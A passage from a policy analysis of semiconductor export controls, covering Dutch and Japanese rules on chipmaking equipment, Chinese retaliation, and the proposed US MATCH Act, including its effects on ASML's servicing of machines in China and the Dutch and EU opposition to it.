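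The gap in the Dutch controls is narrower than it looks. An ASML engineer based in Shanghai may adjust an NXT:1980i, but ASML needs a licence to export from the Netherlands the machine's specially designed parts, its software, and some of the technical information an engineer might need to repair it. The Dutch government could probably make repairs much harder by refusing more of these licences, without a new rule.

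### Protecting know-how

ASML has lost secrets to its own staff more than once. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment over mask-design software that former employees of a California subsidiary had taken to a start-up called XTAL. ASML rejected press reports that called the case Chinese espionage. In February 2023 it disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It said the theft was not material to its business but might have violated export controls. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the former employee had gone to work for Huawei.

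Under the Dutch orders, emailing the design of a listed machine to China without a licence is an illegal export. The 2025 additions extended this to the kind of software taken in the XTAL case. Like the American rules on technology, these rules are hard to enforce against a person who carries the information in their head.

Other Dutch laws cover some of the remaining ways to acquire technology. In May 2025 the Netherlands widened its espionage law to include leaks of sensitive information that is not a state secret, with a maximum sentence of eight years in prison in most cases. Prosecutors must show that the person acted for a foreign government, which would be difficult if an engineer had simply joined a Chinese company. Investors must notify the economics ministry before they take over a Dutch company with certain sensitive technologies, according to Staatscourant (2023). This makes it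 harder for a Chinese company to buy one of ASML's suppliers to obtain its knowledge.

The government also plans to screen people before they can work with the most sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes. The screening could stop a researcher from collecting technology for a foreign state, but it would not apply inside companies such as ASML, where the known thefts of its technology took place.

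Dutch officials say little in public about particular cases. In June 2026, after reports that Washington feared EUV technology had reached China, a member of parliament asked whether the Americans had supplied any evidence. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, declined to discuss contacts with other governments. Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) says that the authorities act when they have grounds for enforcement, and that they had none at the time.

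#### Japan's duty to report

Japan has concentrated on the technology that companies transfer in business deals. Since 30 December 2024, a company must report to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) before it signs certain contracts that would take listed technology abroad. The duty covers investment in foreign companies, contract manufacturing and some other kinds of deal, according to CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre that advises on export controls. METI can then tell the company to apply for a licence.

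The list started with 15 technologies, most of them for making materials and components such as capacitors, copper foil and the metal targets that some deposition machines use as a source of thin films. METI added others in June 2025, including methods for making batteries, and planned to add displays and endoscopes in January 2026. Many of these technologies belong to suppliers rather than well-known toolmakers. A supplier might teach a Chinese partner how to make a material, and the partner could later use that knowledge for the military or stop buying from Japan.

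CISTEC reports that government advisers explained this approach in April 2024. They identified technology transfers, takeovers and departing staff as ways companies can lose technology. A government can stop further shipments of a product if customers start using it for weapons, but it can't take back knowledge. The advisers therefore recommended focusing on technologies in which Japan leads and which other countries want but would struggle to develop.

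The duty to report does not cover an engineer who leaves for a Chinese company. Since 2022, Japan has treated some transfers inside the country as exports. A company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a resident of Japan who is under the strong influence of a foreign government, for example because that government pays them. This addresses people who collect information while working in Japan, but it does not stop a Tokyo Electron engineer who carries no secret documents from taking a job in Shanghai. Japanese export rules also do little about leaks into Japanese companies, such as the TSMC secrets that reached Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

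### Law, sovereignty and sales

The Dutch orders rest on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Article 9 lets a member state control goods not on the EU list if it does so for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government therefore has to justify each addition on security grounds. The American aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China would be a weaker basis under this law. The 2023 order mentions the longer-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies, which leaves the government some room for broader justifications.

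EU law also explains why the orders do not name China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the policy as country-neutral. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May 2026 that officials must judge each application on its merits. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), the minister calls the Dutch approach "surgical". Officials can still refuse Chinese buyers one by one, as they seem to have done for the NXT:2000i, but automatically refusing a whole country would fit badly with this system.

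The Netherlands can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods. The Dutch orders apply specifically to machines that were missing from the EU list, which contradicts the claim in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that neither Japan nor the Netherlands can control such goods. The paper is more convincing when it says that both governments prefer agreements among many countries. These take a long time, and Russia, a Wassenaar member, can block additions to the lists. The paper also points out that EU countries enforce export controls individually, so China can retaliate against the Netherlands alone.

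Sovereignty is a separate concern, because American law can cover a machine made in another country, whereas the Dutch order covers only exports from the Netherlands. Sjoerdsma said that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that the government opposes foreign laws that reach into Dutch trade. But wanting independence can also lead a country to adopt stricter rules of its own. When the Netherlands put the NXT:1980i on its own list, it took over decisions that the US government had been making.

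Japan and the Netherlands would also lose a lot of business under tighter rules. But American toolmakers depend heavily on China too, so lost sales can't fully explain why the allies' rules are weaker. The other reason is probably that the United States sees itself as China's main rival and is willing to give up more sales, while the Dutch economy depends far more on a single company, ASML.

### Chinese pressure on the two governments

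China announced controls on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, within days of the Dutch order of June 2023. Mondaq's *The Netherlands publishes new export control rules for production equipment for semiconductors* noted that observers thought the measures might be related. The timing is consistent with a link, but China was also in a dispute with the United States and did not present the controls as a response to the Dutch order.

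A 2025 dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips, many of them for cars, did more damage. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the American Entity List. On 30 September 2025, the day after the affiliates rule extended American restrictions to companies like Nexperia, the Dutch government gave itself power over the company's decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. CSIS reports that the resulting shortage spread widely and shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

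The Dutch economics minister said specific actions by Nexperia's chief executive led to the intervention, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris* (2025). CSIS thinks American pressure over the affiliates rule was part of the reason. The government could have been worried about both. The government suspended the order on 19 November. The dispute showed how quickly China could hurt foreign manufacturers by withholding cheap components, though it was not about chipmaking machines.

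In 2026 China also issued a decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own country. It lets the government retaliate against such laws and list foreign organisations and people that help carry them out, according to Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026). ASML could then be penalised in China for obeying an American rule and in the United States for ignoring it. A Dutch rule would give China a weaker case under the decree, because the rule would apply only to exports from the Netherlands.

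Chinese officials have recently mixed warnings with offers of better relations. On 17 November 2026 Qu Xun, a Chinese diplomat in Madrid, said that China might share less of its own technology if Europe kept restricting ASML's machines, but announced no new measures (IBTimes UK, *Chinese Envoy Says Dutch ASML Export Curbs Reflect Europe's Fear*). Eight days later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met the Dutch foreign minister in Beijing and praised the Netherlands as a "gateway" for cooperation with Europe. *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese academic who said that the new Dutch government now cared most about economic cooperation. The Chinese government would like this to be true, so the quote is weak evidence that Dutch policy has changed.

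Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota feared that China would cut off minerals needed for cars. A dispute over chipmaking equipment could therefore hurt Japan's car industry, which is several times the size of its chip equipment industry.

Since January 2026, China has banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. It cited the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan rather than chip controls, according to People's Daily Online's *China tightens export controls of Japan-bound dual-use items amid security tensions*. In February and again in June, it banned dual-use exports to 20 more Japanese companies and institutes, and put another 20 under stricter checks. According to CISTEC (2026), the bans also apply to people outside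 China who resell Chinese goods to the banned companies and institutes. China condemns the United States for using the same kind of extraterritorial rule.

In September 2026 China also restricted imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips. The Japanese government protested and began to study the effect on its companies, according to Japan Today's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. The restriction put pressure on Japan's chip industry, although it came during the wider quarrel over Taiwan.

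It is hard to tell how much the pressure has changed either country's controls. The Netherlands does not appear to have added any machines to its national list since April 2025, months before the Nexperia dispute. Fear of retaliation could explain this, but the Dutch government has also had few new American rules to match. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has not substantially updated its own chip controls since December 2024.

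## The US attempt to make allies match its controls

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to adopt restrictions as strict as the American ones. If they refused, the United States would apply its rules to their companies directly.

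### Which machines and companies the bill covers

The sponsors' first House draft of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar sales of certain machines to almost anyone in China, and of almost any equipment to certain Chinese companies.

The countrywide ban would cover machines that China does not yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the world leader's. American officials would have 60 days to draw up the full list, but the draft already names all immersion DUV machines, whatever their overlay, including older models that still need no Dutch licence. It also names tools that deposit cobalt, tools for the vertical connections in stacked memory, and cryogenic etchers, which work at very low temperatures and can cut the deep holes in NAND flash. The draft exempts foreign-owned fabs already in China, such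 as Samsung's in Xi'an, but not new ones.

Lawmakers later dropped the cryogenic etchers, which left immersion DUV machines as the only kind the bill named for a countrywide ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. They also made it harder for officials to leave anything off the list. Under a substitute text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published on 22 April, officials who exclude a listed machine or company must explain their method and certify that the government has no information to the contrary. In June Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, filed a version with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that would also have officials review parts, including DUV light sources, optics and the plates that hold a wafer in place.

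The company restrictions apply to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, to every Chinese toolmaker, and to any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips. They also cover any fab that one of these companies has ever owned, as well as their affiliates, research partners and sister companies. The suspended affiliates rule would miss the sister companies. PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu share an owner with the toolmaker SiCarrier, so the bill would cover all three even without proof that Huawei controls them.

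The draft would restrict nearly everything a toolmaker sells to these buyers. A foreign machine would be restricted if it contained any controlled American part, or even a single ordinary chip. SMIC's and Hua Hong's fabs for older chips would lose access to foreign equipment, as would the advanced fabs.

The draft restricts servicing as strictly as sales. It defines servicing to include both visits and remote work, and covers repairs, software updates, training, help with adjusting a process, and maintenance advice. A ban this broad would cut off some of the expertise that toolmakers' engineers provide to fabs along with spare parts.

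### What happens if the allies refuse

American diplomats would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. If President Trump signed it on 20 December 2026, for example, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027. Under the House draft, officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that an allied government was taking concrete steps towards equal or stricter rules.

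The draft acknowledges that Chinese companies may use such a delay to stock up. At the rate CTS estimates for 2025, Chinese fabs would import about 37 more NXT:1980i machines in 150 days and 59 in 240 days, unless the Dutch government refused the licences.

If a country missed the deadline, the United States could widen the foreign direct product rule to cover that country's machines, or restrict the American parts inside them. For example, ASML owns Cymer, a Californian company that makes light sources for DUV machines. The US government could forbid Cymer to supply light sources for machines bound for China, even if Dutch law allowed the sale. The United States could lift the restrictions on an ally once it adopted matching rules, and would reimpose them if the ally weakened those rules.

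Under the House draft of the act, no president could lift the American controls alone, but the act would expire after five years. The controls would therefore be less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests when it expects the act to make them almost impossible to change.

The Senate bill has the same 150-day deadline and possible 90-day extension as the House draft, but the consequences of missing the deadline differ. The House draft imposes American controls automatically unless officials certify that every supplier country has matched them. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate bill imposes them only if diplomacy has run its course and further delay would materially undermine American security. The Senate bill's text (U.S. Congress) also includes language on encouraging allies to adopt controls.

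ChinaTalk considers the two versions the same in substance and different mainly in tone. They are close on most points, but an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could use the Senate's condition as a reason not to act.

| | House draft | Senate bill | Text reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Extension | Once, up to 90 days, if allies are taking concrete steps | Up to 90 days, with conditions | Not reported |
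| If allies miss the deadline | American controls follow automatically | American controls follow if diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | American controls follow; any conditions not reported |
| Servicing at covered Chinese fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, but no outright ban |

### From committee to the defence bill

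On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 36 votes to 8. Only two of the 22 bills it approved that day met more opposition, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). All 44 members who voted supported two other bills relevant to cases like Applied Materials'. One would raise the civil penalties for export violations, and the other would give the government ten years to bring a case.

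Supporters then tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. In July, *Tech* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that senators planned to add it to their version. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that they had added it by late August, and that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep it in the final law. The chairmen of three House committees made the same request on 12 November.

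Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December that the MATCH Act had overcome the last obstacle to its inclusion in the final package. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it along with two bills on AI chips. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had got a similar chip bill removed from the defence law. The MATCH Act survived the stage at which administrations usually lobby for final changes. But Congress had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

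The main reported change is that the law would no longer rule out servicing restricted machines in China, though companies such as ASML would need American permission. Earlier versions also used licences, so the concession is probably that officials could approve some. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* points out that the right to apply guarantees nothing, because a licence's value depends on which customers and jobs it covers and how long officials take to grant it.

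### How long the machines would last without their makers

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. For example, when the laser in an immersion machine wears out, an ASML engineer has to install a new one from an approved supplier such as Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

Nobody has published a measured estimate of how quickly the machines would decline without this work, and opinions differ widely. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think the machines would stop working within a year. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expect the original bill to make maintenance almost impossible and to freeze China's advanced capacity at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. These two effects are hard to reconcile, since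 capacity would shrink if fabs couldn't maintain their machines.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, some of them through Chinese subcontractors. If the companies had to leave, these engineers would stay and could do much the same work directly for the fabs, probably for higher pay. SMIC would then acquire expertise as it did from TSMC, by hiring the people who have it, and the bill would not prevent that.

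The range matters because China has so many machines. If Chinese fabs started with 350 immersion machines and lost a tenth of them each year, they would still have about 255 after three years. If they lost half each year, they would have about 44. At the slower rate they could probably wait for Chinese replacements, but at the faster rate most advanced production would stop long before Aishengna could build enough of them.

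American toolmakers have been under a similar restriction since October 2022, when they began to need a licence to service advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC has still expanded its 7 nm production, so it evidently found ways to keep its American etching, deposition and inspection tools running or to replace them. Fujian Jinhua did much worse when American toolmakers withdrew in 2018, but it was still trying to start production then. Neither company had to manage without ASML, whose machines are the hardest to replace.

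Chinese fabs would probably run short of parts before skilled engineers. According to ChinaTalk, the bill does not make clear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers after ASML's engineers left. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might supply substitutes, and unauthorised parts makers are common in the industry. Fabs can also strip some machines to repair others. None of this would help for long with damaged lenses, because China has no lens maker equal to Zeiss.

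A machine can also become too inaccurate for advanced chips well before it breaks down. Multi-patterning at 7 nm needs very precise overlay, so a neglected machine might become unusable for that work but still print 28 nm chips. Fabs could keep their best machines and scarcest parts for advanced work and run the others until they failed. A servicing ban might then reduce China's supply of ordinary chips for cars and appliances before it reduced the supply of Huawei's AI chips.

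### The case for the bill and the case against it

Supporters argue that when American companies give up sales to China, companies in allied countries make those sales instead. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts's office, calls this "allied asymmetry". FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that Beijing uses front companies to get around rules aimed at named companies.

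Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted Chinese companies in fiscal 2024 than its three American rivals combined, which is good evidence of a gap between US and allied controls. The figures show that a Chinese fab can still buy from other suppliers after the US lists it, but they don't show how many of Tokyo Electron's sales the American companies would otherwise have made.

The second argument for the bill is that it would wear down machines already in China by restricting their servicing. Chinese fabs have stocked up on immersion machines, so a ban on new sales would come too late to stop them from getting those, and servicing is the main control foreign governments still have over them. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that China can't make its own chips without the equipment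 the bill covers. That is true of new advanced fabs for now. For existing fabs, it depends on how long their machines last, and estimates of that are uncertain. The December concession makes a rapid decline less likely.

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a large financial interest in the matter, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan forecasts a smaller loss, of about 10% of revenue in 2028, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors. ASML also expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, so other customers might buy some of the machines that China could not.

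Dassen's prediction is plausible, because Chinese fabs turned to local toolmakers after earlier restrictions. According to IO+, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and push ASML out anyway. The bill's drafters tried to limit the shift to local tools by aiming the countrywide ban at machines China can't yet match and by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. Aishengna's immersion machine, for example, still contains critical parts from Japan.

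But the near-total ban on equipment for the named companies would have the opposite effect, because SMIC would order etching machines from Naura and AMEC instead of Tokyo Electron.

The lithography specialist who writes as @lithos_graphein has a different objection, that ending ASML's servicing would give Aishengna access to ASML's machines and their data. If ASML left, the fabs would need someone else to maintain the machines and would have little reason to protect ASML's secrets. Aishengna could take over that work and learn how good machines behave over years of production.

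Parts of this argument have support. The EUV team in Shenzhen already takes ASML components apart, and IO+ reports that other critics also expect Chinese chipmakers to dismantle and copy the machines. But Aishengna would have to get past ASML's software before it could read the data, and nobody has shown that it can. It also could not learn from the data how to polish a lens.

Licences for servicing would reduce the risk by keeping ASML's engineers in the fabs, but those engineers would also keep SMIC's machines in good condition, which the bill's supporters want to prevent. Officials could try to approve work only at fabs that make older chips, but it would again be hard to know what each fab makes.

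### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Dutch ministers have lobbied against the act for months. In June they made their second trip to Washington in a short period to discuss it. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after the talks.

The Dutch government objected more strongly as the defence bill neared completion. On 18 November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government considered the act's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands aimed to stop the bill from passing. Berendsen and the Chinese foreign minister also issued a joint declaration supporting continued consultations on export controls, according to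 Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*.

On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Parliament largely backed ASML and wrote to its American counterparts (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). The cabinet then sent its own letter to Congress. On 4 December Sjoerdsma also rejected the compromise on servicing and said that if the bill passed, the government would look for ways to resist its application.

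The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what ASML may do, so a milder rule on servicing did not satisfy it. ASML would still need US permission for work that Dutch law allows. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, also said existing rules and agreements make the act unnecessary. That argument is weaker, because those rules have allowed the sales that Congress objects to.

The Netherlands has some leverage, since American chipmakers can't make advanced chips without ASML's machines. Jetten would not say whether the government might use that leverage but ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. Withholding machines from American customers would hurt ASML too, and could lead the United States to withhold Cymer's light sources in return.

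### What the EU could do

EU trade ministers discussed the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was no leakage from Europe. If he meant illegal shipments, no proven case contradicts him, but the American complaint is mostly about lawful sales.

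Sjoerdsma said the other ministers had agreed that the bill was a European problem, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not react impulsively.

One of those instruments is the Blocking Statute, which the EU adopted in 1996 after the United States penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba. It forbids European companies to obey foreign laws that the EU has listed, unless the European Commission gives them permission. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. To use the statute against the MATCH Act, the EU would first have to add the act to the list.

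The statute has not worked well against American pressure. The EU extended it in 2018, when Trump restored sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had much more to lose in the United States. ASML would face a similar choice because it has important customers and suppliers in America. The statute also couldn't force Cymer to ship a light source from California.

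The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, would put pressure on the United States instead of ASML. If a large majority of member governments agree that a foreign country is using trade measures to force a policy change, the EU can respond with tariffs or limits on services and public contracts. A law that threatens American controls unless the Netherlands changes its own rules seems to qualify. But retaliation could endanger the EU's wider trade agreement with the United States, and other member states might not accept that risk for one Dutch company.

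A dispute in 1982 suggests that European resistance can work. President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less likely to cause such a serious dispute, because the allies have had years of warning and the bill threatens certain companies rather than national energy supplies. This looks optimistic given how strongly the Dutch have reacted. If the MATCH Act passed, Trump would also need Congress to repeal it, whereas Reagan could withdraw his order alone.

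### Japan's caution and China's threats

The Japanese government appears to have said much less in public than the Dutch government, although Japanese companies are just as exposed. Chris McGuire, who supports the bill, says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. The bill would limit what Tokyo Electron can sell and service in China, and the countrywide ban would cover Nikon's immersion machines.

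Japan may prefer to negotiate privately, or to let the Netherlands argue instead. It is also less able to side openly with Beijing while the two countries are in a dispute over Taiwan. If Japan matched the American rules, it would risk the severe retaliation that Chinese officials threatened in 2024 over the same issue of sales and servicing.

China has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism", tv3.lt reports. Under its 2026 decrees, foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, as ASML might if it stopped servicing a Chinese fab. Beijing could also restrict more raw materials. Its trade truce with Washington runs only until 10 January 2027, after which it might let its suspended controls on rare earths return.

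ChinaTalk suggests that China may retaliate less than usual because Congress would impose the restrictions, so Trump could tell President Xi that the administration had no control over them. That claim would be less convincing if Trump signed the defence bill without objecting. The administration would also still decide how strictly to enforce the law and, if the December compromise survives, which servicing licences to grant. Sjoerdsma has already described implementing the act as the administration's choice, and China could press Trump on the same point.
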